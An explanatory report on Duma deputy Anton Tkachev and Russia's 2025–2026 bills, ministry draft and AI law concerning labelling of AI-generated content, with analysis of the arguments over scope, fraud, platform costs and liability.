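# Anton Tkachev and mandatory labelling of AI-generated content in Russia

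## Who is Anton Tkachev, and what has he said about labelling AI-generated content?

Anton Tkachev is a deputy in the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, where he works on information technology for New People, a small liberal to centre-right party. In 2025 and 2026, Russian deputies tried more than once to introduce mandatory labelling of AI-generated content, a legal duty to mark images, video, audio or text made wholly or partly by a neural network. By July 2026, Tkachev was first deputy chair of the committee that had reviewed one of those bills. He often comments on AI, but web and news searches found no dated statement in which he calls for mandatory labelling, and no labelling bill in his name.

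Tkachev comes from Voronezh, a city in south-western Russia. He graduated from the Plekhanov Russian University of Economics, worked at its centre for the digital economy, and ran New People's Voronezh branch. Alexey Nechayev, who also founded the cosmetics company Faberlic, founded the party in March 2020. In the 2021 election New People won about 5.3% of the vote and 13 of the Duma's 450 seats, and two independents joined its group. Tkachev entered the Duma on 27 October 2021, aged 27, after another New People deputy, Sergey Chudaev, gave up his seat. A group of fifteen cannot pass laws alone, so any influence Tkachev had over AI law probably came more from his committee post than from his party's votes.

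That post was on the Information Policy Committee, which also handles information technology and communications. It is unclear when he took it up. He lost both the post and his seat after the September 2026 election, although he had headed New People's list for the Belgorod, Voronezh and Kursk regions. A month after the new Duma first met on 30 September, New People deputy Ilya Gorbashev resigned, and the party's central committee chose Tkachev to replace him, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Новые люди» передадут вакантный мандат в Госдуме бывшему депутату Ткачеву* (2026). The election commission had registered him as a deputy by 3 November, as Парламентская газета's *ЦИК передал вакантный мандат депутата Госдумы Антону Ткачеву* (2026) reported.

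Tkachev is back in the Duma, but on a different committee. On 17 November the Duma put him on its new Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence, which has nine members, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутат Ткачев вошел в состав Комитета Госдумы по цифровому развитию* (2026).

### Two kinds of label, and how a bill becomes law

A visible label is a notice that a viewer can see or hear, such as the words "Generated by AI" across the corner of a video. A machine-readable mark is data that software can detect but a person usually cannot, such as the invisible watermarks that Anthropic's Claude models are to put into their output (Захарова, 2026, *Эксперт Костунов рассказал о новых возможностях маркировки ИИ-контента*). A law can require either or both. One Russian draft would have made the owners of AI services put both kinds on AI-generated advertising, according to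 the law firm Lidings' *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*.

Anyone who posts a video can meet a requirement to caption it, but a watermark generally has to come from the company whose model made the file, and a platform then needs software to detect it.

A bill on either kind of label takes the same route. After deputies introduce it, a committee reviews the text and sends it to the Duma Council, which organises the chamber's agenda. The committee also advises the chamber to pass or reject the bill. A first deputy chair's influence is greatest at this committee stage. The full Duma then votes up to three times, on the general idea in the first reading, the amendments in the second, and the final text in the third. After that, the bill goes to the upper house and to the president for signature.

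Many bills never get that far. Business Magazine's *Russian Duma Committee Rejects Bill Mandating AI-Generated Content Labeling Online* (2026) reported that the Information Policy Committee recommended rejecting a labelling bill in April 2026. That June, the Duma rejected a 2025 bill on labelling AI-made video. A deputy can support labelling in an interview or announce a draft, but the legislative process starts only when a bill is formally introduced.

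### His record on labelling

The searches found no statements by Tkachev about labelling from 2023 to 2025, the years when one would expect him to have called for it. This is weak evidence that he made none, because the news results all dated from mid-2026 or later, and the searches did not cover the Duma's bill database, New People's website, his own channels, or the archives of the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti and of the parliament's newspaper. He may well have spoken about labelling in one of those places. The bill database would be the best place to start, because it lists the sponsors of every bill.

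Until such a statement is found, there is no basis for crediting him with a particular scheme. It is unknown whether he would cover text as well as video, whether he would put the duty on platforms, the people who post, or AI services, and what penalties, if any, he would want. A later labelling bill, which reached the Duma in August 2026, came from Communist deputies rather than his party, according to РИА Новости's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке материалов, созданных с помощью ИИ* (2026).

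It is also easy to credit Tkachev with another deputy's words. Two other deputies named Anton speak about labelling and have held similar posts. Anton Gorelkin was a deputy chair of the Information Policy Committee and explained the committee's objections to the labelling bill in April 2026. Anton Nemkin is first deputy chair of the new AI committee, on which Tkachev now also sits, and described the coming rules for platforms in RT's *Российские платформы введут маркировку ИИ-контента с марта* (2026). A third deputy, Alexey Tkachov, has the same surname in Russian. Russian outlets' headlines often attribute one deputy's opinion to "the State Duma", as they did for both of the 2026 interviews discussed below. A quotation about labelling from "the first deputy chair of the Duma committee" needs checking for the full name, the committee and the date.

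### What he said about AI in 2026

On a related question, Tkachev told Zvezda, the Russian defence ministry's television channel, on 28 July 2026 that courts should treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance, which counts towards a harsher sentence. He was backing a proposal from the Investigative Committee, a federal agency that investigates serious crimes. Its chairman, Alexander Bastrykin, had said the committee had drafted a bill with tougher punishments for crimes committed with information technology, AI, VPNs or proxy servers.

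His reasons in Звезда's *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (2026) were mostly about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that pass for real ones. He said fraudsters use AI to imitate the voices and faces of their victims' relatives, and he accused Ukraine's psychological operations units of making fairly convincing deepfakes. He added that people increasingly trust technology automatically and don't check where something came from. He compared AI to a pistol, which is unremarkable at a shooting range but makes matters worse when someone uses it to kill. He also cited a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the approach of superintelligent and fully autonomous systems, and warned that criminals with such a tool would be much more dangerous.

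Tkachev added that he had already proposed the aggravating circumstance while the relevant bill was being drafted. That suggestion concerns sentencing and is the closest thing here to a legislative proposal of his own on AI.

The other interview came at about the same time, shortly after President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first general law on AI on 26 July. A Moscow engineering company had dismissed a senior manager for disclosing trade secrets after she sent work documents to her personal address and uploaded others to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service. A court refused to reinstate her. Asked about the case, Tkachev said that ethical limits were enough and that he saw no need for a separate law on how companies use AI, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *В Госдуме считают лишним регулирование применения ИИ в корпоративных делах*. He called the problem one of "corporate hygiene" and said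 confidential papers should not leave the company, whether through a chatbot or a social network.

He also described two categories of model under the new law. The "national" model would be open to all citizens, with some protection but no serious limits on ordinary use. The "sovereign" model would probably serve the security services and closed parts of the economy, and would run on Russian hardware and software. He said that even there, staff should not send secret documents around.

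The deepfake interview gives some reason to think Tkachev would favour mandatory labelling. If people believe what they see and don't check the source, a visible label is an obvious remedy because it informs them when they need it. But Tkachev responded to the same worry by proposing an aggravating circumstance, which applies to a criminal after the crime. Mandatory labelling applies beforehand to everyone the law covers, including people who have made a harmless picture. His pistol comparison fits an aggravating circumstance better, since its point is that the tool is fine in honest hands, but it is also compatible with labelling, because states license guns for sport shooters too.

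The corporate interview is less informative. In it, Tkachev argued that leaking documents already breaches confidentiality, so the involvement of AI changes little. That argument doesn't apply to labelling, because a rule about company secrets doesn't help a viewer tell whether a video is real. At most, the interview shows that he doesn't want a new AI law for every problem that involves AI.

The most direct evidence of Tkachev's commitment to mandatory labelling would be his opinion of the labelling clause in the 2026 AI law, but no comment by him on it has turned up. BFM.ru's *Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной* (2026) reported that the final bill dropped the duty to label and only required platforms to give users the option. A committed supporter of mandatory labelling would have had reason to complain. Tkachev didn't mention the clause when he discussed the law with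 Агентство «Москва», but that interview was about a leak of company documents, so his silence there is not good evidence either way.

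## How far did mandatory labelling get in the Duma, and who would have had to label?

The Duma has never passed a law requiring AI-generated content to be labelled. It rejected a bill on AI-made video in June 2026, and a month later it passed a general AI law that leaves labelling up to the user. Two more proposals for mandatory labelling followed in August. The proposals differed on who would have to label: the platform that carries a video, the company whose AI made it, or the person who posts it.

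### From an idea to a bill

The idea came up in 2023, before any of these texts, at the Russian Technological University (RTU MIREA) in Moscow. About a year later Anton Nemkin, then a member of the Information Policy Committee, described a bill in preparation. Realnoe Vremya's *Labelling AI-generated content* reported that deputies were studying other countries' laws and consulting experts, and summed up the aim as a visible but unobtrusive label. It is unclear what became of that draft. Realnoe Vremya's *‘Made using AI’*, from the same period, raised the possibility that Russia would make large technology companies do the labelling. Searches found no source for an instruction on labelling that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin supposedly gave the Ministry of Digital Development (the Digital Ministry) in February 2024.

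Calls for a legal duty to label became more definite in 2025. In April, while deputies were discussing an early draft law on AI, Andrey Svintsov proposed mandatory labelling as the first step in regulating the technology, as www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025) reported. In July Sergei Boyarsky, chair of the Information Policy Committee, also called for mandatory labelling of texts, videos and images, arguing that "a person has the right to know who wrote the text", according to www1.ru's *Created by Non-Humans* (2025). Despite his support, his committee recommended rejecting a labelling bill nine months later.

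### The 2025 bill on AI-made video

Dmitry Gusev, Alexey Zhuravlev and Mikhail Delyagin, none of them from New People, introduced bill 1069302-8 on 14 November 2025. It would have amended Russia's main law on information to require labels on "synthetic video material". According to the law firm KKMP, the bill defines this as video that someone has wholly or partly created, altered or processed with AI, so that the resulting image imitates real objects, people, events or actions.

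So content fell under the definition only if it was produced using AI and imitated something real. That clearly covers a deepfake of a politician or a staged scene of an event that never happened. It is less clear whether it covers a genuine recording cleaned up with AI. KKMP could not tell whether removing noise or correcting colours would count, and many ordinary editing programs now use AI for both.

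Each synthetic video would have needed a visible label and a machine-readable mark. The label had to read "Created using artificial intelligence" or "Generated by AI" and stay prominent throughout the video. The mark, stored in the file's metadata, had to record the use of AI, the date of marking, and an identifier for the owner of the online resource that carried the video. It had to remain after copying and downloading and be impossible to remove without special tools. It would not have recorded who made the video or with which model.

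The duty fell on the "owner of an information resource". Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Law on Information, Information Technologies, and the Protection of Information*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, explains that this means the owners of social networks, video hosts and other online systems. The people who make videos had no duty to declare them as AI-made. Platforms would therefore have had to find AI-made videos themselves, and KKMP warned that they might also have to check everything already on their sites.

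Sostav's *Госдума отклонила законопроект об обязательной маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026), relaying Коммерсантъ, described a broader bill that would have required a mark on any generated product, including images and texts. This is probably a mistake, because KKMP sets out the definition in detail and states that text, images and audio fall outside it. Digital Policy Alert's entries from both November and June also describe a bill on video materials.

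When Gusev presented the bill to the Duma, he said that anyone who posts an AI-made video on social media without saying so is liable for it. The law firm reads the bill as making the owner of the resource liable. These accounts would be consistent if a personal page or channel counted as an information resource owned by the user, but neither summary describes the bill that way. Gusev may have been describing the effect he wanted. The bill's text, which is in the Duma's database, would be a better guide than his speech.

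A companion bill, 1069331-8, would have added the fines to the Code of Administrative Offences in a new article. Citizens would have paid 10,000 to 50,000 roubles, officials (including company managers) 100,000 to 200,000, and companies 200,000 to 500,000. The top fine was worth about $5,900 at the exchange rate of August 2026. That is small for a national social network, but a platform with many unlabelled videos might have faced many fines. The fine for citizens does not prove Gusev right about users, because a private person can also own a website.

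The Duma returned the companion bill on 28 November 2025 because it lacked the government's official opinion, which the constitution and the Duma's rules required. Searches found no sign that the sponsors resubmitted it. The main bill went ahead without it, so even if the Duma had passed the labelling duty, fining anyone for breaking it would have required another law.

The Duma followed the committee's April recommendation and rejected the main bill on 10 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *State Duma rejected Bill amending Law on Information* confirms the date. Gusev argued that 70% of citizens cannot tell an AI-made video from a real one. Anton Gorelkin spoke against the bill, calling it hard to implement. None of the reports gives a vote count or a breakdown by party, so how New People voted and whether Tkachev took part are unknown. Both could be checked in the Duma's roll-call record,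 which might be the most direct available evidence of Tkachev's position on labelling.

### The Digital Ministry's draft and the 2026 AI law

Before that vote, on 18 March 2026, the Digital Ministry had published a separate draft law on AI for public comment, which included mandatory labelling. KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) describes a two-stage system.

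The owner of an AI service, such as a chatbot or an image generator, would have had to include a warning in the audio, visual or other material the service produced, in one form that people could perceive and another that software could read. A contract could have waived the form meant for people if the waiver was specific and informed, but the machine-readable form would have stayed.

Platforms with more than 100,000 daily users in Russia would also have had to check AI-generated material for the warning and, if it was missing, add it or delete the material. The draft acknowledged that software cannot detect AI-generated content with certainty and would have required platforms to tell users so in their terms of service.

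This draft was more complete than the deputies' bill. It covered more than video, and its labelling duties began with the companies best placed to know that a file is AI-made. It provided for administrative liability for people who deliberately remove a warning, but it created no new offences itself, so the size of any fine would have depended on other legislation. It was due to take effect on 1 September 2027.

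The plan soon lost support. By late March, Gorelkin was proposing to label human-made work instead, according to www1.ru (2026). On 8 May, the state broadcaster's news site Вести reported in a headline that online resources would not be responsible for checking AI content. By 4 July, the final version no longer included the duty to label, BFM.ru reported. Large companies and business associations had criticised the first version and got some of what they asked for, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026). A presidential council that reviews changes to the Civil Code had also criticised the first version, though its reported objections were about civil law and copyright. It is unclear from these accounts whose objection led to the removal of the duty to label.

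The Duma passed the bill, number 1271570-8, in first reading on 7 July and in second and third readings the next day. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ. The labelling clause takes effect on 1 March 2027.

News reports differ on who must comply on that date. RT, quoting Nemkin, named large online platforms. In Вести, the IT expert Ilya Kostunov named Russia's "national sovereign" AI models. Law-firm summaries of the text indicate that the duty falls on both platforms and AI providers, and that Kostunov's description of the models is too narrow.

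Anyone who makes a large foundation model available must let people who create audio or visual material include a warning that AI was used, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law defines a large foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The provider and the user agree on the warning's wording and placement. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) likewise describes this duty as applying to the owners of large models in general, with no exception for models that lack sovereign or national status.

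On the platform side, Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- people use the site or program to create personal pages and share information
- the information is in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples
- the site can carry advertising aimed at consumers in Russia
- more than 500,000 users in Russia visit within 24 hours

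Meduza counted media outlets and marketplaces among the platforms covered, but under the first condition on Pepeliaev Group's list, a large news site without personal pages would be exempt.

A platform that meets all four conditions must let its users add a warning when they post AI-generated audio or visual material. It does not have to look for such material itself, a media specialist told Известия in *Кнопка для нейросети* (2026). The clause does not cover text. Users can ignore the option, although a platform may require labels in its own rules. Denuo treats such rules as a private matter between the platform and its users. As of August 2026, a company that failed to offer the label faced no specific penalty, according to sl.legal.

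Compared with the March draft, the threshold for platforms rose from 100,000 daily users to 500,000, and the duties to check and delete disappeared. AI services no longer have to label what they produce. In October, Nemkin said that a button alone would not be enough, and that the mark must not get lost and must stay noticeable, according to a RIA Novosti report relayed by RT. The law-firm summaries mention no such requirement.

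### Two new proposals in August 2026

Within a month of the signing, two groups were trying to make labelling mandatory again.

One was a working group of the same presidential council on civil law. Its draft amendments to the AI law and the Civil Code would require users of AI models to label the images, audio and video they make, according to CNews's *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями* (2026). A state body would decide the label's format, content and placement, as Newslab reported, whereas the July law leaves these to the user and the provider. The draft set no liability for a missing label, according to Sostav. The phrase "will be obliged" in CNews's headline is premature for a working group's draft.

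The other was a formal bill from four deputies in the Communist Party's group, whom Парламентская газета named on 17 August as Nina Ostanina, Sergei Obukhov, Alexey Kornienko and Mikhail Matveev. Ведомости reported in *Маркировку контента предложили переложить на сервисы ИИ-генерации* (2026) that the bill would require those who give people access to large AI models to label material that the models create or alter. The government would set the format and procedure, according to Sostav. The bill revives the first stage of the Digital Ministry's March plan. The reports mention no second stage in which platforms check, and no fines.

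The Communist bill arrived a month before the September election, and searches found no committee decision or vote on it in the old Duma or the new one, and no record of anyone introducing the working group's draft as a bill. Tkachev's new committee seems a likely place for either to end up. One of its members, Dmitry Shatunov, has suggested a narrower measure. He said in October that music platforms might have to label AI-made tracks and move fully generated ones into separate charts, according to RT.

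### One video under each scheme

Suppose a woman in Voronezh uses a Russian AI service to generate a realistic clip of a bridge collapsing. She posts it on a social network with several million daily users, and no viewer can tell that it is AI-made.

| Scheme | Who must act | Who is fined if the clip has no label |
|---|---|---|
| Bills 1069302-8 and 1069331-8 (November 2025) | The network adds a visible label and a metadata mark | The network's owner, 200,000–500,000 roubles |
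| Digital Ministry draft (March 2026) | The AI service labels the clip; the network checks, then adds a missing label or deletes the clip | No fine set; she would be liable if she had deliberately removed the label |
| 2026 AI law (from March 2027) | The AI service and the network each offer her a label | Nobody, since she may decline |
| Working-group draft (August 2026) | She labels the clip | Nobody so far |
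| Communist Party bill (August 2026) | The AI service labels the clip | No fine reported |

Only the two 2025 bills specified the size of the fine for a missing label. If Gusev's account of them was right, she would have had to pay 10,000 to 50,000 roubles.

If she instead makes the clip at home with a downloaded model, no AI service handles it. The Communist bill might then require nobody to label it, unless offering a model for download counts as giving access to it. Under the March draft the network's check would still apply, and under the 2025 bill the network would still have to find and label the clip. The working group's draft would still make her responsible. Under the law Russia passed, she would see the network's option to add a warning but could skip it.

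## What did industry, officials and experts object, and do the objections hold?

Critics argued that mandatory labelling would cover nearly everything online, that fraudsters would ignore it, that enforcing it would cost platforms too much, and that nobody had settled who would be liable for a wrong label. Better drafting could fix the scope and liability problems, but evasion is harder to fix, at least if the aim is to stop fraud. The critics were responding to bills, drafts and other deputies' proposals, and searches found no source linking their objections to Tkachev.

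### Why people wanted a label

Sergei Boyarsky based his right-to-know argument on the news media. According to www1.ru, he said many outlets already use AI to produce material automatically, so readers may not know whether the author is a person. His argument applies even when nobody is lying, because a reader may want to know that software wrote a match report whose scores are all correct.

Other supporters worried more about deception. Igor Drozdov, a deputy chairman of the state development corporation VEB.RF, backed labelling in May 2025 because AI can make digital copies of real people, www1.ru's *Сделано ИИ* (2025) reported. Anton Gorelkin, who later became a leading opponent of the labelling bill, said in June 2023 that labelling deepfakes, with liability for spreading them unlabelled, seemed "an effective measure", according to Realnoe Vremya.

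Dmitry Gusev told the Duma that deepfakes fool 70% of people, according to Sostav, whose account gives no source for the figure. Searches found no study of video with that result. The nearest match is a 2025 test of still pictures by MWS AI, an AI company in the telecoms group MTS. In that test, 1,600 adults saw four AI-generated images and six real photographs.

Three of the generated images were portraits from a neural network that specialises in faces. Fewer than 40% of respondents identified each of these as AI-made, and 81% took one of them for a photograph of a real person, according to MWS AI's *Over 60% of Russians Cannot Tell a Deepfake Picture*. A general-purpose model made the fourth image, and 76% recognised it as AI-generated. A majority recognised only three of the six real photographs as genuine, so most respondents were right about four of the ten pictures.

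Gusev may have rounded up the "over 60%" in MWS AI's headline, but this is a guess. The test supports the narrower claim that most people cannot recognise a good AI-made portrait. It did not cover video, where movement and sound give viewers more clues. MWS AI also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it offers fraud-detection software. It also reports that a VisionLabs deepfake detector identified all the generated images.

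The mistakes about real photographs are a problem for labelling too. Labels on AI-made pictures can help someone who thinks a real photograph is fake, but only if such pictures carry them so reliably that a missing label is good evidence that a photograph is real.

There is also some evidence that the public wants labels. A 2025 survey by the recruitment site SuperJob found that 56% of Russians favoured a law requiring them on AI-made video, audio, images and text, while 15% were opposed and 29% unsure. Realnoe Vremya's *AI content labelling*, which reported these figures, gives no sample size. Opposition was higher among people under 34 (17%) than among those over 45 (10%). The figures do not cover whether supporters would accept a fine for forgetting to label their own videos.

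### Would everything need a label?

Gorelkin said in April 2026, "We would have to label 90% of the entire internet," Business Magazine reported. A month earlier he had told the news agency TASS that AI made more than half of the content on social platforms and that the share might grow to 90%, according to www1.ru. In April he seems to have treated that forecast as current fact. Marina Kim, then first deputy chair of the Information Policy Committee, put the current share at 70% in August, up from 20% not long before. The reports give no source for any of these numbers. Andrey Shurikov, the director of a research institute, used a similar forecast to argue for labelling. In 2025 he asked the prime minister to make it mandatory because AI would soon make about 90% of internet content.

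Andrey Svintsov, a deputy chair of the same committee, objected that AI can be defined so broadly that a duty to label would end with a mark on all content. He told TASS in August 2026 that an ordinary photo filter is AI processing. Говорит Москва's *Депутат ГД назвал бессмысленной идею маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026) uses the word "pointless" in its headline. The remarks it quotes do not include that word, though it is a fair summary of them.

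This reversed Svintsov's position of April 2025, when he proposed mandatory labelling and called control over AI content "an inevitable measure", according to www1.ru. Neither report explains the change. Photo filters were already common in April 2025, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Between the two statements, his committee had advised against a labelling bill and the Duma had made labels optional, and he may have been defending that outcome.

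The obvious reply to both deputies is to require labels on less content. Since March 2024, YouTube has required them only on realistic AI-made content that could mislead viewers, Realnoe Vremya reported. YouTube's rule exempts animation, colour adjustments and beauty filters. Ivan Nikanov, deputy director of the AI Institute at Innopolis University, similarly proposed labelling news, political content and images of real people, without strict control over creative work and education.

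The bill that Gorelkin opposed covered only video that imitates something real, so it could not have required labels on 90% of the internet. Svintsov's objection about filters applies better to the bill, because its definition did not clearly exclude simple edits. An explicit exemption like YouTube's would have solved most of that problem.

Lawmakers would still have to define what must be labelled. Alexander Khinshtein, then a Duma deputy, said that labelling would first require legal definitions of terms such as "deepfake" and "neural network", according to www1.ru's *Tightening the Screws on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The legal scholar Vladimir Nikishin argued in *Регулирование генеративного ИИ* (2026) that the lack of an agreed definition of a deepfake makes it harder to design effective rules. Airat Khairullin, Tatarstan's digital minister, asked how much a person must contribute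 before a joint work no longer counts as AI-made.

A test based on realism avoids Khairullin's question, because it depends on whether a viewer would take the result for a recording, regardless of how much of it a person made. The test has to cover more than identifiable people, though, because the portraits that fooled MWS AI's respondents apparently showed nobody in particular.

A narrow rule would also leave part of the supporters' case unmet, because it would not help Boyarsky's reader, who wants to know whether a person or a program wrote an ordinary article. Supporters who want labels for that reason have to answer the scope objection in full, and none of them seems to have done so.

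### Would fraudsters comply?

Gorelkin also said that scammers "would not label anything". Alexander Tokarenko, a member of an association of information-security managers, went further in Говорит Москва's *Эксперт усомнился в эффективности обязательной маркировки ИИ-контента* (2026). He said that only law-abiding people would label AI content, and that a false sense of security is much worse than a false sense of danger.

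He may well be right. Nobody relies on a missing label when few people label AI-generated content, but as more honest people do so, viewers learn to trust unlabelled videos, and a fraudster's video becomes more convincing. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and searches found no Russian experiment on it.

Much of the fraud officials describe also happens outside social networks. Vadim Ferenets, in *«Регуляторный топор» против фейков* (2026), reported on a meeting about deepfakes that Deputy Digital Minister Alexander Shoitov led on 13 May 2026. His examples include callers who clone a relative's voice, and an Amsterdam man who altered selfies to match other people's passports and opened 46 bank accounts. Labels on social media posts would not have stopped either kind of fraud. The Interior Ministry counted 690,000 internet frauds in Russia in 2025, but Ferenets does not say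 how many involved AI.

Tokarenko suggested building the mark into the AI system, so that labelling would depend less on the user's honesty. A bank could then, in principle, check a selfie for a machine-readable mark. But he doubted that this would work across countries, since each has its own AI systems. A fraudster could also try to remove the mark, or run a downloaded model that adds none. Russia's 2026 AI law does not cover small models, including those based on open-source code, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) noted when the government was finishing the draft.

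Marking at the source would still catch careless fraudsters and make fraud harder for others. It would also inform viewers about the many realistic videos that are made without ill intent but mislead people once they spread. Evasion is therefore a strong objection to using labels to fight fraud, but a much weaker one to using them to inform viewers.

### Could platforms afford to find it all?

Gusev told the Duma that labelling needed "no additional costs". That is roughly true for a person who captions a video, but his bill put the duty on platforms. Besides finding AI-made videos, old and new, they would have had to change how they upload, convert and moderate files so that marks survive, according to KKMP. Gorelkin objected similarly to the Digital Ministry's March draft, saying that checking for labels would force social networks to spend heavily on automated tools, which he called irrational.

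Detecting AI-generated content is the harder part. In November 2025 RWB, a joint venture of the online retailer Wildberries and the advertising company Russ, opened a free service that checks whether an image is AI-generated. Its developers say it is up to 95% accurate, according to Akchabar's *RWB is a free tool for detecting deepfakes* (2025).

At that accuracy, a large platform would make many mistakes. Suppose 100,000 pictures arrive in a day, 5,000 of them AI-generated, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It finds 4,750 of the AI-generated pictures and misses 250. It also flags 4,750 of the 95,000 real ones, so half of the labels it triggers are wrong. If half the uploads are AI-generated, as Gorelkin believes, only one label in twenty is wrong, but the detector misses 2,500 AI-generated pictures a day.

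At the May meeting, the Interior Ministry nevertheless proposed building deepfake detection into messengers and social networks, and having platforms label content instead of authors. This makes sense for a body that investigates fraud, since a fraudulent author will not add a label.

It would be cheaper to have AI services mark their output and platforms read the marks, because reading a mark is easier than guessing from the picture. A law could also exempt videos uploaded before it took effect, which would remove the need to audit old material. The cost objection is therefore stronger against the 2025 bill than against the ministry's draft, which started with the AI services.

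### Who answers for a wrong label?

Speaking against the bill in June 2026, Gorelkin said its sponsors had not specified at what stage the label is applied or who is liable if it is wrong. Коммерсантъ also cited the lack of clear liability rules as a reason for the bill's defeat.

The criticism was fair. The companion bill on fines dealt with missing labels, and neither bill seems to have covered false ones. If a platform's detector labels a genuine recording of a bribe "Generated by AI", the official in it can cite the label to claim the recording is fake. Ferenets reports that deepfakes have already weakened trust in digital evidence and made court cases harder.

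In response, lawyers at Kutafin Moscow State Law University proposed at the same meeting that the law divide responsibility between AI providers, users and platforms, require both a visible label and a machine-readable mark, and penalise anyone who removes or forges them. They would treat unlawful use separately from labelling, since whether a video is labelled does not determine whether it is libellous or harmful.

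A law might require providers to add the mark and platforms to keep it intact, and penalise users who remove it. It would still have to cover honest mistakes, such as a detector's false alarm. But other laws routinely settle such questions, so unclear liability is a reason to rewrite a bill rather than abandon the idea.

### What companies said and did

Searches found very little from the large Russian companies. In August 2025, Yandex was developing an invisible mark for AI-made images, video and audio with the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The mark would let people check whether a picture came from Yandex's image generator, Shedevrum, and the developers were considering opening the system to the whole market, according to www1.ru's *AI fakes won't pass* (2025). Searches found no report of a launch and no statement by Yandex for or against a legal duty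 to label. They also found no position from the bank Sber or the social-media company VK, and no evidence that either labels voluntarily.

In May 2026, Gorelkin said that Russian platforms gave users no tools for labelling content or reporting fakes because they feared extra costs and unequal terms with foreign services. He added that they had not tried to regulate themselves, and urged them to act before the "regulatory axe" fell.

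Foreign companies had begun introducing labelling earlier. Besides YouTube's rule, OpenAI announced in February 2024 that it was labelling all images made in ChatGPT and through its developer interface, and Meta was starting to label AI content on Facebook and Instagram.

Bulat Ganiyev, co-founder of the technology company Technocracy, cited YouTube and Instagram as evidence that no law is needed. He argued that platforms lose users if they fill up with junk, so they will label AI content of their own accord. But if Gorelkin was right about Russian platforms, this incentive had not worked on them. The 2026 AI law will at least require large ones to offer the tool from March 2027. According to BFM.ru, experts saw room for self-regulation in that voluntary approach, but did not expect it to solve deepfakes and fraud on its own.

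### Labelling human work instead

If AI makes most of what is online, it might be easier to label human-made work instead. Gorelkin proposed this in March 2026, comparing such work to a "farm product" on a shop shelf. In August Svintsov said a similar approach was being worked on. Kim spoke of "green content", like vegetables grown without pesticides, in Lenta.ru's *В Госдуме высказались о маркировке созданного без использования ИИ контента* (2026). She was more tentative than some headlines suggested, since Вести quoted her as saying she had a feeling that such labels would soon be necessary.

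Labelling content made without AI has one advantage, which is that the people who would apply the label want it. An illustrator who draws by hand, for example, benefits from saying so. Yulia Ablets of the non-profit organisation Dialog Regions made this case in РИА Новости's *Эксперты предложили маркировать контент, созданный без ИИ* (2026), comparing the label to "handmade" on clothes or food.

Labelling human-made content seems to offer less protection against deepfakes than the mandatory AI labelling it would replace. A fraudster can evade AI labelling by leaving the label off, but under this scheme he can add a false "made by a human" label that makes his fake look more trustworthy. Svintsov's photo filter example is also a problem for the scheme. If a filter counts as AI, hardly any picture taken on a phone would qualify as human-made, and if it does not, his main argument against labelling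 AI content fails.

Someone would also have to check the claim that a person made the work. An inspector can visit a farm and test a tomato for pesticides, but finished text usually carries no proof of how it was written. Detectors would make the same mistakes as before, and some honest authors would be refused the label. Photographers could show original camera files and illustrators could show sketches, so a voluntary certificate might work for news agencies, publishers and artists with time to document their work. It would not work for a passer-by who films an accident and posts the video a minute later, although the authenticity of such videos often matters most.

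Gorelkin accepted in May that his approach needs a way to verify the claims. Reports of remarks by Gorelkin, Svintsov and Kim do not identify a body that would do this.
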